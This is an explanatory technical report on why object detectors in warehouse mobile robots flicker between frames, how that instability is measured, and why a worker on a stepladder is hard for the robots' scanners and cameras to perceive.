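# Unstable perception in warehouse robots and the safety of people near them

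## What is perceptual instability, and where does it arise in a warehouse robot?

Perceptual instability is a fault in which a machine that recognises objects with cameras and other sensors changes what it reports about an object without a corresponding change in the object. For example, a robot's camera may photograph a stationary stepladder five times in half a second while the software returns "ladder", "ladder", nothing, "shelf", "ladder". If the robot sets its route and speed partly from these results, the changes can affect how it moves near people.

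The warehouse robots in this report are autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), driverless vehicles that plan their own routes and mostly carry things. Amazon's Proteus moves heavy carts over long distances inside the company's fulfilment centres, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. The MiR1200 Pallet Jack, made by Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), carries up to 1,200 kg, according to Machine Design's *AI-Powered Pallet Jack Detects Warehouse Obstacles*.

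An older kind of vehicle, the automated guided vehicle (AGV), does similar work on a fixed route. Kara (2021), in *ANSI/RIA R15.08 standard redefines industrial mobile robots*, explains how the American safety standard R15.08 distinguishes AGVs from AMRs. An AGV follows an exact guide path, physical or virtual, and waits for any obstacle to clear, while an AMR computes its path from its current surroundings and can drive around the obstacle. Amazon has used both. The Kiva vehicles it acquired in 2012 navigated by barcode stickers on the floor. Proteus, which was meant from the start to work around people, is described by Wessling (2022), in *A decade after acquiring Kiva, Amazon unveils its first AMR*, as the company's first fully autonomous mobile robot.

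Recognizing objects is useful to a robot when it is free to drive around them. An AGV only needs to detect that something is in the way. An AMR has to choose whether to stop, slow down or pass, and how much room to leave if it passes. The right choice depends on whether the object is a shelf, a pallet or a person, so a wrong or wavering classification can affect an AMR's movement in more ways than an AGV's.

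### One camera frame, from lens to wheels

The running example is an AMR that drives at 1.5 m/s down an aisle towards a worker on a stepladder, with a forward camera that delivers 10 frames a second. Both figures are ordinary. New Equipment Digest gives 1.5 m/s as the speed of the MiR1200, and *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes a factory system that detects obstacles in images taken ten times a second, although its cameras hang from the ceiling. The robot travels 15 cm between frames. If the ladder comes into view at 6 m and the robot does not slow down, it arrives in four seconds, or 40 frames.

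Each frame goes first to an object detector, a trained model that marks objects in an image with a box, a class label and a confidence score. For a warehouse aisle, it might return a box labelled "person" with a score of 0.83 and another labelled "ladder" with a score of 0.56. The software then discards every detection that scores below a confidence threshold. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a threshold of 0.5 in its experiments. At that threshold, a small drop in the ladder's score, from 0.56 to 0.48, would cause the software to discard the detection.

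To locate a detected person on the floor, a robot needs their distance as well as the box around them in the image. Some robots measure distance with a depth camera or a laser scanner, while others estimate it from the image alone. The warehouse system in *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) finds people with YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, then estimates each body's three-dimensional position from a single colour image.

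Next, the software links the new detection to earlier ones in a track, a record of an object's position, speed and label over time. A common way to match them is to check how much the new box overlaps the last one. The delivery robot in *Look Further* (2026) passes its detections of people through a Bayes filter, which weighs each new measurement against the estimate so far. The robot uses the filter to make the detections consistent over time and to judge whether a person is coming towards it.

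The robot then places the tracked objects on a map. Industrial AMRs usually use an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into cells and marks each as free or occupied. *Vision-Language Model Reasoning for Contextual Semantic Mapping in Intralogistics* (2026) points out that such a grid doesn't record what kind of object occupies a cell. To treat people differently from shelves, a robot therefore needs something extra, such as a wider margin around every cell where the detector has placed a person. Finally, a planner searches the map for a route, picks a speed, and sends commands to the wheels. The next frame arrives a tenth of a second later, when the robot has moved 15 cm, and the sequence repeats.

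Many AMRs steer by geometry and use recognition for only one narrow job. The MiR1200 uses it to find pallets, and MiR's *Efficient Automation, Collaborative Innovation* says that the detection system continually updates the path planner while the robot moves. Broader recognition is arriving piecemeal. In *Robots, Forklifts, and AI for Safer, Smarter Warehouses*, Moyer (2025), a product manager at the robot maker Locus Robotics, wrote that her company's robots "will be able to" recognize forklifts.

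### A second channel that does not recognise anything

Many AMRs have another, much shorter route from sensor to wheels. A safety laser scanner, which is a certified sensor, measures distances around the robot in one flat plane a little above the floor. If it detects anything inside a set area, called the protective field, the robot stops. This channel has no labels, scores or tracks, so it responds to a shin and a cardboard box in the same way.

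The scanner channel is safety-rated, meaning its makers designed and certified it to a stated limit on dangerous failures. The recognition channel generally has no such rating. MiR's *General safety precautions* for the MiR1200 states that the laser scanners are the robot's only safety-rated sensors and that they work only in their own plane. At any other height, only the 3D cameras and proximity sensors might detect an obstacle. Suppliers of detectors make the same distinction. Deans, writing for Ultralytics, which sells YOLO models, says the product does not replace a validated safety system.

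Navigation and safety functions are separate, but they can share hardware. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads trailers, uses the same lidar units (laser distance sensors) for both. Dirt on a shared sensor could disturb both functions at once.

Perceptual instability, as used here, arises mainly in the recognition channel. Where the certified channel covers the hazard, a flickering label may cause nothing worse than an awkward detour. The instability becomes dangerous where the certified channel does not cover the hazard, as with a worker standing on a ladder, well above a scanner plane near the floor.

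### Four forms of instability

The first form is dropout, in which the detector finds the ladder in one frame and misses it in the next, though it is still in view. *Albireo* (2026), which presents a method for running video detection on small computers, shows how the tracker can lengthen the gap. A single miss may delete the track. When the detector finds the ladder again, the software opens a new, tentative track and may wait for several detections before it reports the object. If it waits for three, one missed frame leads to three frames without a reported ladder, and the robot travels 60 cm between the last report and the next.

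In label switching, an object's bounding box stays in place but its class changes. *Bridging Images and Videos* (2022) lists "semantic flicker" between similar categories among the common failures of trackers that handle many object classes. The obstacle stays on the map, so the robot would react only if it treats classes differently, for example by passing people at a different distance than shelves.

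A bounding box can also jump in position or size while its label stays correct. According to Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, this matters because driver-assistance systems estimate relative speed and time to collision from the rate at which a box changes, so a jittering box makes the estimated time to collision jitter too.

Finally, the robot may detect an object that isn't there. For one frame, the detector returns a person in the empty aisle beside the ladder. Chen and colleagues observe that such false detections seldom persist from frame to frame, so they appear as very short tracks.

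The table shows invented but typical outputs for four successive frames, with an ordinary error that does not change in the last row.

| | 6.00 m away | 5.85 m | 5.70 m | 5.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ladder | ladder | ladder | ladder |
| Dropout | ladder | nothing | ladder | ladder |
| Label switching | ladder | shelf | ladder | shelf |
| Jumping box | ladder | ladder, 20 cm left | ladder, 20 cm right | ladder |
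| Object from nothing | ladder | ladder and a second person | ladder | ladder |
| Steady error | shelf | shelf | shelf | shelf |

### Why a steady error is a different problem

A steady error is a wrong or missing detection that stays the same from frame to frame. It may be far more dangerous than flicker, yet by any measure of stability it looks excellent. Zhang and Wang's measures make this plain. Their fragment error counts how often an object switches between detected and missed, divides by the number of opportunities to switch, and averages over all the objects in a video:

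E = (1/N) · Σ fₖ / (tₖ − 1)

N is the number of objects, tₖ is the number of frames in which object k is present, and fₖ is the number of switches. Over the 40 frames of the approach, a detector that finds the ladder in every second frame switches 39 times, the maximum, and scores 1, the worst possible value, while a detector that never finds it scores 0, the best. Zhang and Wang's measure of position jitter also ignores consistent errors. It uses the standard deviation of the box's offset, so a box that is always 10 cm too far left incurs no penalty. They intended this, since they leave constant offsets to the accuracy score.

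Combining several frames can remove an error that varies, because the correct frames outnumber the wrong ones, but it can't remove an error that all the frames share. Boston Dynamics engineers once spent hours finding out why a Stretch robot kept driving away from an obstacle that was not there. The company traces the trouble to a fine spider web across one of the base lidars, an error that averaging frames would not have removed. For steady errors, the options are better training data, another kind of sensor, or keeping the difficult object out of the building. MiR, for example, instructs customers not to place ladders where the robot works.

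Instability is also easier for a robot to detect in its own perception than a consistent error. Chen and colleagues measure instability without human-labelled images by assuming that real objects move smoothly and do not suddenly appear or disappear. A robot could in principle apply the same test while driving, but the test would miss a ladder that the detector labels "shelf" in all 40 frames.

The boundary between steady and unstable errors is less clear than the definitions suggest. An error that lasts 20 frames and then corrects itself is steady for 3 m of travel but unstable over the whole approach. A better detector can also turn a steady error into an unstable one. Chen and colleagues found more gaps and short tracks with RetinaNet than with SSD, a less accurate detector. They attribute this to RetinaNet sometimes detecting difficult objects that SSD probably misses altogether. Detecting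 a ladder intermittently is better than never detecting it, but the output is less stable.

### Why accuracy per frame misleads

Developers usually report a detector's quality as mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, averaged over classes. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025), for instance, reports 100% mAP@0.5 for a mobile robot that acts according to the type of object in front of it. The "0.5" means that a detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the detected box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover together.

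That allows a lot of jitter. A box of the right size can shift sideways by a third of its width and still count as correct, because the shared area is then 2/3 of a box and the total area is 4/3, a ratio of one half. For a ladder 60 cm wide, this is 20 cm to either side. A box that was 20 cm too far left in one frame and 20 cm too far right in the next would be correct both times. If the frames were 0.1 s apart, that shift would give a stationary ladder an apparent sideways speed of 4 m/s.

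Measurements show that accurate detectors are not always stable. Zhang and Wang found only a low correlation between accuracy and stability on videos of pedestrians and cars. Chen and colleagues compared seven detectors on a general video collection. The most accurate, DRN, reached 69.4% mAP but had a continuity error (gaps and short tracks together) of 1.145. TSSD, which carries image information over from earlier frames, reached only 65.4% mAP but had a continuity error of 0.762, and its boxes jittered least. These are old detectors and none of the footage was from a warehouse, so the figures are weak evidence about robots on sale today. However, mAP scores each frame separately, so it cannot measure stability across frames in newer models either.

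A recogniser that is very accurate per frame can still make many errors because it processes so many frames. At 10 frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. A recogniser that is right in 99.9% of them is wrong in 36 frames every hour, or 288 over an eight-hour shift.

Whether 36 wrong frames an hour matter depends on how they are distributed, and errors do not occur independently. In a video that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the misses clustered at the beginning, where motion blurred the picture, and at the end, where objects blocked one another. If errors were independent, the probability of three in a row at any given point would be one in a billion, and a robot would encounter such a run about once in 28,000 hours of driving. Requiring a few frames to agree would then nearly solve the problem. In the worst case, however, all 36 wrong frames in an hour are consecutive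 and last 3.6 seconds, during which the robot travels 5.4 m, nearly the whole approach to the ladder.

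## Why does a recogniser change its answer when the scene has hardly changed?

A trained detector normally returns the same result every time it processes the same frame, as Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*. If a robot's detector reports a ladder in one frame and nothing in the next, the two images must have differed, even if nobody could see how. An explanation therefore has to cover both what alters the pixels while the scene stays still and how the software turns a tiny alteration into a different answer.

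### From a small change in score to a different answer

A confidence threshold can turn a small difference in score near the cut-off into a different answer. Suppose the ladder's score varies around an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the threshold is 0.5. If the variation follows a bell curve, the score falls below the threshold in 31% of frames, or about 12 of the 40 in the approach. With the same variation around an average of 0.62, it falls below in about one frame in 740, even though the detector is equally sensitive to noise. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make detection of this ladder steadier, but it would also let through more false detections and make objects that score near 0.4 flicker instead.

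Scores that hover near the threshold don't explain every changed answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They showed one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a picture of butterflies and asked whether it contained two monarchs. The model answered yes, but it answered no after they shifted the image by two pixels. Across many small shifts, the probability of the answer swung widely instead of staying close to 0.5. When scores vary this widely, moving the threshold would not help much.

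A small change can also alter the result when a detector removes overlapping boxes. Many detectors propose several boxes for one object and then apply non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any lower-scoring box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) sets this limit at 0.5, on the same overlap scale as in mAP@0.5. Suppose one box surrounds the whole ladder and scores 0.56, while another surrounds the lower two-thirds and scores 0.55. A little noise can reverse their order, so that NMS keeps the smaller box and the reported ladder is missing its top third. The boxes around two workers who stand close together may overlap by 0.49 in one frame and 0.51 in the next, where NMS deletes one box and the detector reports only one worker.

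Tung and colleagues applied NMS before they measured anything, so their results don't show how much instability it causes. NMS is clearly not the only cause. Recent YOLO versions can produce their final boxes without it, and one of these, YOLO26x, still missed objects briefly and often in the tests of *Albireo* on 200 dashcam clips. When the software filled in such misses from each object's earlier motion, average precision rose to 0.617, from at most 0.578.

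Objects of a kind the model never learned are a harder case. Many classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities that add up to one across the known classes. If a model with no class for ladders is shown one, it still has to divide all the probability among other classes, perhaps 0.34 for "shelf", 0.33 for "chair" and the rest elsewhere. No class has a clear lead, so a slight change in the image can switch the answer from one wrong class to another. Detectors that score each class separately may instead give the object a low score in every class, and the detection then appears and disappears as its highest score crosses the threshold.

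Open-vocabulary models, which match parts of an image to category names the user supplies, also have this problem. In *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, Jamwal (2026) lists ambiguity between such categories and changes in viewpoint, scale and occlusion among the reasons labels fluctuate.

### Why a shift of one pixel matters

Most layers of an image-recognition network respond to a ladder's edge in the same way wherever it appears in the image. Downsampling is the exception. To save computation, and to take in a larger area at once, the network repeatedly halves the width and height of its internal image, in the simplest version by keeping every second value. Take a row in which the edge of a ladder rail produces one strong response:

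0 0 9 0 0 0 → keep the first, third and fifth values → 0 9 0

If the ladder moves one pixel to the right, the response vanishes:

0 0 0 9 0 0 → keep the first, third and fifth values → 0 0 0

Real networks combine neighbouring values before discarding any, which reduces the effect but does not reliably remove it. After the width has been halved five times, each value corresponds to 32 pixels of the original width. The output then shifts exactly with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels.

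de Langis, Fulton and Sattar (2020), in *An Analysis of Deep Object Detectors for Diver Detection*, studied detectors for underwater robots that work beside people. They cite a finding by Azulay and Weiss that a shift of a single pixel can produce a radically different representation in a network's deepest layers. They also point to the training photographs. In popular collections such as ImageNet, objects tend to appear in certain parts of the picture, and training on shifted copies does not fully make up for it.

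A driving robot produces such shifts all the time. Suppose its camera images are 640 pixels wide and cover about 56 degrees, and the ladder stands 1 m to the side of the robot's line of travel. At 6 m the ladder appears 100 pixels from the centre of the image, and one frame later, at 5.85 m, it appears at 102.6 pixels. So even on a perfectly smooth floor, the ladder's image moves by two or three pixels between frames and grows by 2.6%.

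### What alters the pixels

A parked robot would avoid these shifts, but its detections could still flicker. Paul and colleagues showed this by removing outside causes one at a time. They set up motionless models of people and cars under a fluorescent lamp, filmed them with a network camera and counted the objects that YOLOv5 detected correctly. Their main measure is the change in that count from one frame to the next, as a share of the objects present:

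F2 = |d(i) − d(i+1)| / mean(g(i), g(i+1))

Here d(i) is the number of objects detected correctly in frame i, and g(i) is the number actually there. A second measure, F10, is the difference between the highest and lowest counts in ten successive frames. The table gives the largest values recorded.

| Conditions, all without motion | F2, maximum | F10, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent lamp | 17.4% | 19.0% |
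| Uncompressed frames, fluorescent lamp | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Uncompressed frames, flicker-free lamp | 8.7% | 13.0% |

Compression and lamp flicker both contributed to the frame-to-frame fluctuation, but about half of it remained without them. In a scene with 23 objects, a fluctuation of 8.7% would mean that two objects appeared or vanished between successive frames. Some changes don't affect the count, because the detector can lose one object while finding another. The effect occurred with more than one detector and camera. EfficientDet, another detector, fluctuated by up to 13.0% under the cleanest conditions. With YOLOv5 on the same scene, the maximum was 13.1% for one camera and 4.4% for a camera from a different maker.

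Paul and colleagues attribute the remainder to the camera. Video cameras keep adjusting exposure time and gain (the amplification of the signal) so that the video looks smooth to a human viewer, and each adjustment slightly changes the pixel values. This explanation is plausible, but the process of elimination alone does not distinguish the effect of these adjustments from that of random sensor noise, which also changes from frame to frame.

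The effect of compression on a detector's consistency probably depends on whether each frame is compressed separately. Tung and colleagues compressed frames this way using the lossy WebP format, and found that this and other image corrections made detectors more consistent, with a gain of up to 5.1% for the best correction. Compressing each frame separately removes fine noise, whereas video compression encodes many frames as differences from others, so quality can vary along the sequence. A robot that reads its own camera directly may avoid video compression, but a system that relies on streamed video from ceiling cameras probably will not.

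Lamp flicker can produce long runs of errors rather than isolated ones. A fluorescent lamp that flickers 120 times a second completes exactly 12 cycles between frames at 10 frames a second, so a camera with a short exposure would record it at the same brightness each time. In practice neither frequency is exact, so the brightness drifts slowly from frame to frame, and the ladder may stay dim for many frames in a row.

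Motion blur adds to the problem, and turning causes far more of it than driving straight. With a 10-millisecond exposure and the camera described above, driving at 1.5 m/s blurs the ladder by about a quarter of a pixel at 6 m, while turning at 60 degrees a second blurs it by about six pixels.

Partial occlusion also changes with the robot's position. The edge of a pallet covers slightly more of the ladder in one frame than in the next. De Langis and colleagues found that a large share of the divers their detectors missed were either overlapped by another diver or cut off by the edge of the image. Tall objects in an aisle are also cut off, because their tops leave the picture as the robot approaches.

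### How researchers measure instability

Zhang and Wang's fragment error is the share of opportunities to switch between detected and missed at which an object does so. Other measures count different things, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of recognisers.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, judge a model by its worst frame in a short window:

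A = (1/N) · Σ minᵢ

N is the number of sampled frames. For each sampled frame i, minᵢ is 1 if the model correctly classifies every similar frame within k frames of it, and 0 if the model gets any of them wrong. The researchers set k to 10. When k is 0, the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

Tung and colleagues compare neighbouring frames in pairs. Of the s objects present in both frames, the detector finds m₁ only in the first and m₂ only in the second. The consistency of the pair is

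C = (s − m₁ − m₂) / s

and the consistency of a video is the average over all its pairs of neighbouring frames. For a single object that stays in view throughout, this equals one minus the fragment error.

Both of these need people to label the objects first. The label-free measures of Chen and colleagues use the software's own tracks instead. One of them, the tracklet fragment error, divides the frames in which a tracked object went missing by the total length of all tracks:

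TFE = Σ mₙ / Σ tₙ

For track n, mₙ is the number of missed frames and tₙ is the track's length. A companion measure gives the share of tracks with at least one miss. Before such terms are added to the continuity error, each is rescaled with log₁₀₀(1 + 99x), which enlarges small values, so a 1% share of misses counts as 0.15.

The next table applies the measures to three invented detectors that watch one ladder for 40 frames.

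| Behaviour | Correct frames | Correct throughout the window (k = 10) | Consistency | Share of track missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses frames 5, 15, 25 and 35 | 90% | 0% | 79% | 10% |
| Misses frames 19 to 22 | 90% | 40% | 95% | 10% |
| Never detects the ladder | 0% | 0% | 100% | no track |

The detector that misses four frames in a row scores at least as well on every measure as the one with four scattered misses. But it lets the robot travel 75 cm between detections of the ladder, compared with 30 cm for the other detector. The longest gap matters at least as much for safety as the number of gaps, and none of these measures captures it.

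Robots that build a labelled map need a measure of what happens in the map. Leng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory*, divide space into small cubes, or voxels, and give each a class such as "car" or "free". After each update they calculate

V = (voxels that were not free before and have now changed class) / (voxels that are not free now)

and average V over all frames. As defined, V also counts correct changes, for instance when a car drives off and its voxels become free.

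Jamwal uses the whole history of each voxel instead. He adds up the evidence for each class and divides the largest sum by the total, so a voxel labelled "ladder" three times and "shelf" once has a stability of 0.75. Importantly, a voxel that the camera saw only once scores 1, the maximum.

### Measurements from 2019 to 2022

Shankar and colleagues studied how much the small changes that occur naturally in video harm recognition. They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators compared the frames in pairs. They discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the label was wrong or the images visibly differed.

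The remaining frames looked the same to people, but the models gave different answers for them. Across 45 classifiers, the median drop from ordinary accuracy to worst-frame accuracy was 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. Three detectors lost between 12.5 and 15.7 points of mean average precision, with a median of 14. They still lost about 11 to 12 points when the labels were ignored, so their bounding boxes were unstable as well as their labels.

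Further training did not reliably reduce the drop. On the first set, training on video frames raised the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-50, from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at 15 points. Training on images with artificial noise, blur or compression left it at 15.6 points. On the second set, further training on video reduced the drop from 13.2 points to 9.4.

One bad frame out of about 21 counts as a failure here, so a drop of 16 points does not mean that 16% of frames were wrong. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and colleagues, which used a milder measure and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. The worst frame matters if a single frame can change the robot's route, but the average is a better guide if the robot combines several frames and the errors don't cluster.

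Tung and colleagues measured the consistency of four detectors on street and pedestrian videos from the MOT Challenge, a tracking competition, and found values from 83.2% to 97.1%. Those values would mean one to seven switches between detected and missed for one ladder over the 39 frame pairs of the approach. The competition videos run at up to 30 frames a second. At 10 frames a second, neighbouring frames differ more, so consistency would probably be lower.

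In their tests, the more accurate detectors were also more consistent. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite when they compared RetinaNet with SSD, so a buyer can't infer stability from accuracy. De Langis and colleagues compared SSD with a version that carries information over from earlier frames, using about 105,000 images of divers. The two were similarly accurate, but the version with memory lost divers less often.

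### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Those detectors are all old now, and the standard tests for their successors do not provide comparable figures. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of the YOLO family, notes that most YOLO benchmarks still evaluate individual images, although many applications run on continuous video. The newer figures here come from other kinds of model.

Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels and asked vision-language models the same question each time. For five freely available models, at least one shift changed the answer on 11% to 24% of images, and any single shift changed it in 4% to 8% of cases. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell within the same range, with at least one change on 19% and 17% of images.

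*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that more recent models still change their answers when a picture's exposure changes slightly. The study tested them on up to 15 lighter or darker variants of each picture in a set of science questions. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on at least one variant for 9.6% of pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 for 21.7%, although both answered more than 90% of the unaltered questions correctly. The rates were higher for two smaller open models, at 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B.

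Those are rates per picture after 15 attempts. The rate for a single variant could be as low as a fifteenth of that, or 0.6% for GPT-5.5. Jung and colleagues also describe strictly repeatable settings only for the open models. A model that runs on a company's servers can give different answers to the same question, so part of the commercial models' rates may be unrelated to exposure.

The test more relevant to robots used pictures of robot arms handling objects, with questions about distance, reach and the next action. It covered only the two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on 19.1% of pictures when the exposure changed, 15.4% when the lens was smudged and 16.8% when there was motion blur. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 26.3%, 27.0% and 33.0% respectively.

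In one case Qwen3-VL-8B produced the same text for both versions of a picture until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The explanations then diverged and ended in different predictions of what the robot would do. Texts mostly diverged where the two most likely next tokens (words or word fragments) were close in probability. Their probabilities differed by less than 0.3 at 93% of the points where two texts diverged, compared with 11.7% of other points. So a model that reasons in words has many points at which a small change in the picture can change the next word, and an early change can alter the conclusion.

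In Jamwal's drone study, the camera's own movement explained only about an eighth of the flicker. He ran an open-vocabulary model with eight classes over 20 frames from each of five outdoor scenes. On average, 30.25% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next. Some changed because the drone had moved and the same pixel now showed a different spot on the ground. When he used depth and camera position to compare the same physical points, 26.24% still changed.

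The three-dimensional map built from the same frames had an average stability of 0.957, but this figure was inflated by voxels seen only once, which score 1 automatically. In a comparison with three broad classes, 57.9% of the voxels had been seen only once. Voxels seen more than once averaged about 0.87. Adding a small error to the depth measurements raised the apparent stability from 0.957 to 0.978, because fewer observations then fell into the same voxel. A supplier could therefore report a high stability figure for a map in which the robot had seen most voxels only once.

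Leng and colleagues found a similar amount of change in road driving. With FB-OCC, an existing system that combines 16 frames, V averaged 12.18%. Their own system, ST-Occ, which keeps a running memory of the scene, reduced it to 8.68% and was also more accurate. Most of the reduction came from the memory, which brought V down to 9.25% before they added ways to handle uncertainty and moving objects. Even with ST-Occ, about one voxel changed at each update for every twelve that were occupied.

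### What carries over to a warehouse

The mechanisms should carry over to warehouses almost unchanged. Thresholds, downsampling and automatic exposure work the same way in an aisle as on a street, and a robot's own driving produces the pixel shifts. The rates may not carry over, because none of these experiments was filmed in a warehouse, and none included a result for ladders. In the most detailed recent map data, Jamwal had too few repeated observations of people to draw a conclusion about them. For moving cars, which he could measure, apparent stability fell from 0.960 to 0.773 when he counted only voxels seen at least three times.

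A warehouse might be easier for a detector because the lighting is mostly artificial, the range of objects is limited, and an operator can train the detector on footage from the actual building. Paul and colleagues report that retraining YOLOv5 to withstand the camera's adjustments reduced tracking mistakes by about 40%. But a low robot's camera sees people and ladders from an unusual angle, and de Langis and colleagues note that common training sets consist mainly of head-on views. Long rows of similar racks may also produce many near-ties. These figures don't show which effect is larger.

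An operator could begin to investigate the causes with little equipment. If the robot is parked in front of a ladder, any flicker in the detections must come from the lamps, the camera or the image processing. Repeating the test at 1.5 m/s adds pixel shifts and blur, and a third run with a turn adds more blur. Software could then calculate Chen and colleagues' measures from the recorded tracks, along with the longest gap in each track. Somebody would still have to watch the video, because a ladder that the detector never found would leave no track.

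## Why is a ladder, with a person on it, hard for a robot to perceive?

Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020) warns that the MiR250 robot may drive into a ladder or scaffold while someone is standing on it, and that the person could fall. The warning appears again in the company's *MiR250 Quick Start* (2023), version 2.1, which is the version listed on its product page, *MiR250 HW 2.0 SW 2.x*. The warning doesn't give a reason, but the positions and limits of the robot's sensors suggest several. Some would make the ladder appear and disappear in the robot's data, while others would keep the worker out of the data altogether.

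Suppose the stepladder in the running example is 60 cm wide, with rails 25 mm across and steps 25 cm apart. The worker is 1.75 m tall and stands on the third step, so their feet are 75 cm above the floor and the top of their head is at 2.5 m.

### What the safety scanner measures

The MiR250's two safety scanners cover the full circle around the robot, but they detect only objects that cross a plane 20 cm above the floor. In an example from Mobile Industrial Robots, the scanners detect only the four legs of a chair. They would likewise detect only the stepladder's legs, because its lowest step is 5 cm above the plane. The worker's feet are 55 cm above the plane, so the scanners can't detect the worker at any distance.

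They can detect the rails, though less dependably from far away. A scanner sends out beams at fixed angles, so the gap between neighbouring beams grows with distance:

gap = distance × angle in radians

Beams 0.5 degrees apart are 52 mm apart at 6 m, 35 mm at 4 m and 17 mm at 2 m. Infinitely thin beams would have about a 72% chance of hitting a given 25 mm rail at 4 m, and would be certain to hit it only within 2.9 m. Real beams have some width, which narrows the gaps, but a beam that only grazes the rail returns less light.

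Scanner makers also state a resolution, which is the width of the narrowest object the device must detect anywhere in its protective field. A common setting for mobile robots is 70 mm, roughly the width of a lower leg. At 4 m, at least two of the same thin beams always hit a 70 mm object, but at most one hits the ladder's rail. The scanner may well detect the rail and stop the robot in time, but a safety assessment shouldn't count on this because the stated resolution doesn't cover objects that narrow.

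Stepping off a ladder creates another problem because the worker's foot enters the scanner plane from above, possibly well inside the protective field. People usually walk into the field across its outer edge, which leaves the robot room to stop. The robot maker OTTO Motors warns in its *OTTO 100 V2.4 Operation and Maintenance Manual* (2020) that its lidar cannot protect people who run or jump into the robot's path. A foot that comes down just in front of a passing robot leaves it equally little room to stop.

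### Thin, shiny and open structures in depth images

Depth cameras cover some of the space above the scanner plane. The MiR250 has two, which detect objects up to 1.8 m above the floor at a distance of 1.2 m. At that distance they could measure the worker from the feet to about the waist. The robot uses them only for navigation, not as part of its safety system, although certified 3D sensors exist. It treats their output as a cloud of points and doesn't recognise objects or people in it, so it can't mislabel a ladder, though the ladder can still be missing from the cloud.

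Many depth cameras work by stereo matching, which finds the same spot in two images taken side by side and calculates distance from how far it has shifted:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between lenses / distance to object

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 cm apart, a ladder rail 4 m away shifts by 7.5 pixels between the two images, and a shelf 1 m behind it shifts by 6 pixels. The software has to separate the two using that 1.5-pixel difference. The rail is only about four pixels wide, and matching software usually compares small patches instead of single pixels. In a patch nine pixels wide, the shelf fills more than half the area, so the software may assign the shelf's distance to the rail, and the rail disappears from the point cloud.

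Time-of-flight cameras, which measure how long emitted light takes to return, have a related problem. A pixel that covers both the rail and the shelf mixes their light and may give a distance between the two. The cameras' range can also be short. According to *Autonomous mobile robots*, by the sensor maker ifm, the company's camera suits distances up to 4 m, which the robot in the example covers in 2.7 seconds.

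Bare aluminium makes both methods less reliable because a shiny surface can reflect light away from the camera or show it a reflection of something else. Mobile Industrial Robots states that the MiR250's cameras do not detect transparent or reflective obstacles well, and that their depth measurements are unreliable on repetitive patterns. A metal ladder in front of long racking could cause both problems at once.

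Software often deletes small groups of isolated points as noise, so it can remove the few points that the camera measures on a thin rail. MiR cautions that changing the camera filter or the settings for clearing obstacles may affect detection above and below the scanner plane, and tells customers to test the robot after any such change.

### Ladders in training data

A robot that does recognise objects can identify a ladder only if its detector has a ladder class. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (2026) describes this as a general limit of detectors on building sites, since they find only the kinds of object defined in advance.

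Whether a detector can recognise ladders depends on its training set. COCO, the usual starting point for YOLO models, has 80 object classes and no ladder. Training on COCO treats an unlabelled ladder as background, which teaches the model to report nothing there. Objects365 and LVIS have many more classes, including ladders. LOCO, a collection of logistics images, covers pallets, small load carriers, stillages (metal storage frames), forklifts and pallet trucks, but neither ladders nor people. Fine-tuning a detector on LOCO alone would therefore improve its detection of pallets but not of workers.

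A detector can be trained to recognize ladders and still do it badly, and its overall score would barely change. That score, mean average precision, gives each class equal weight, so with 365 classes, a detector that failed on every ladder would lose at most 0.27 points out of 100. A buyer needs the score for ladders alone, preferably on images from a low, moving camera, and none of these general benchmarks provides it.

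Newer tests of vision-language models do include ladders, but in questions about workplace rules. *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a benchmark for logistics hazards, includes workers on A-frame or mobile ladders without a properly worn helmet. The warehouse labelling rules in *General Hazard Detection* (2026) count stepladders as ladders and treat reaching above shoulder height on one as a violation. A model could answer such questions correctly without giving a robot a usable position for the ladder.

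### How the worker looks from a low camera

Even without a ladder class, a detector might find the worker, since general training sets contain many people, but few of those people look like a worker on a ladder. The rules in *General Hazard Detection* require workers to climb facing the steps, so a robot approaching from the climbing side sees the worker's back. The worker's arms may also be raised towards a shelf. From the other side, the steps and rails partly block the robot's view of the worker's legs. The robot's viewpoint is also unusually low.

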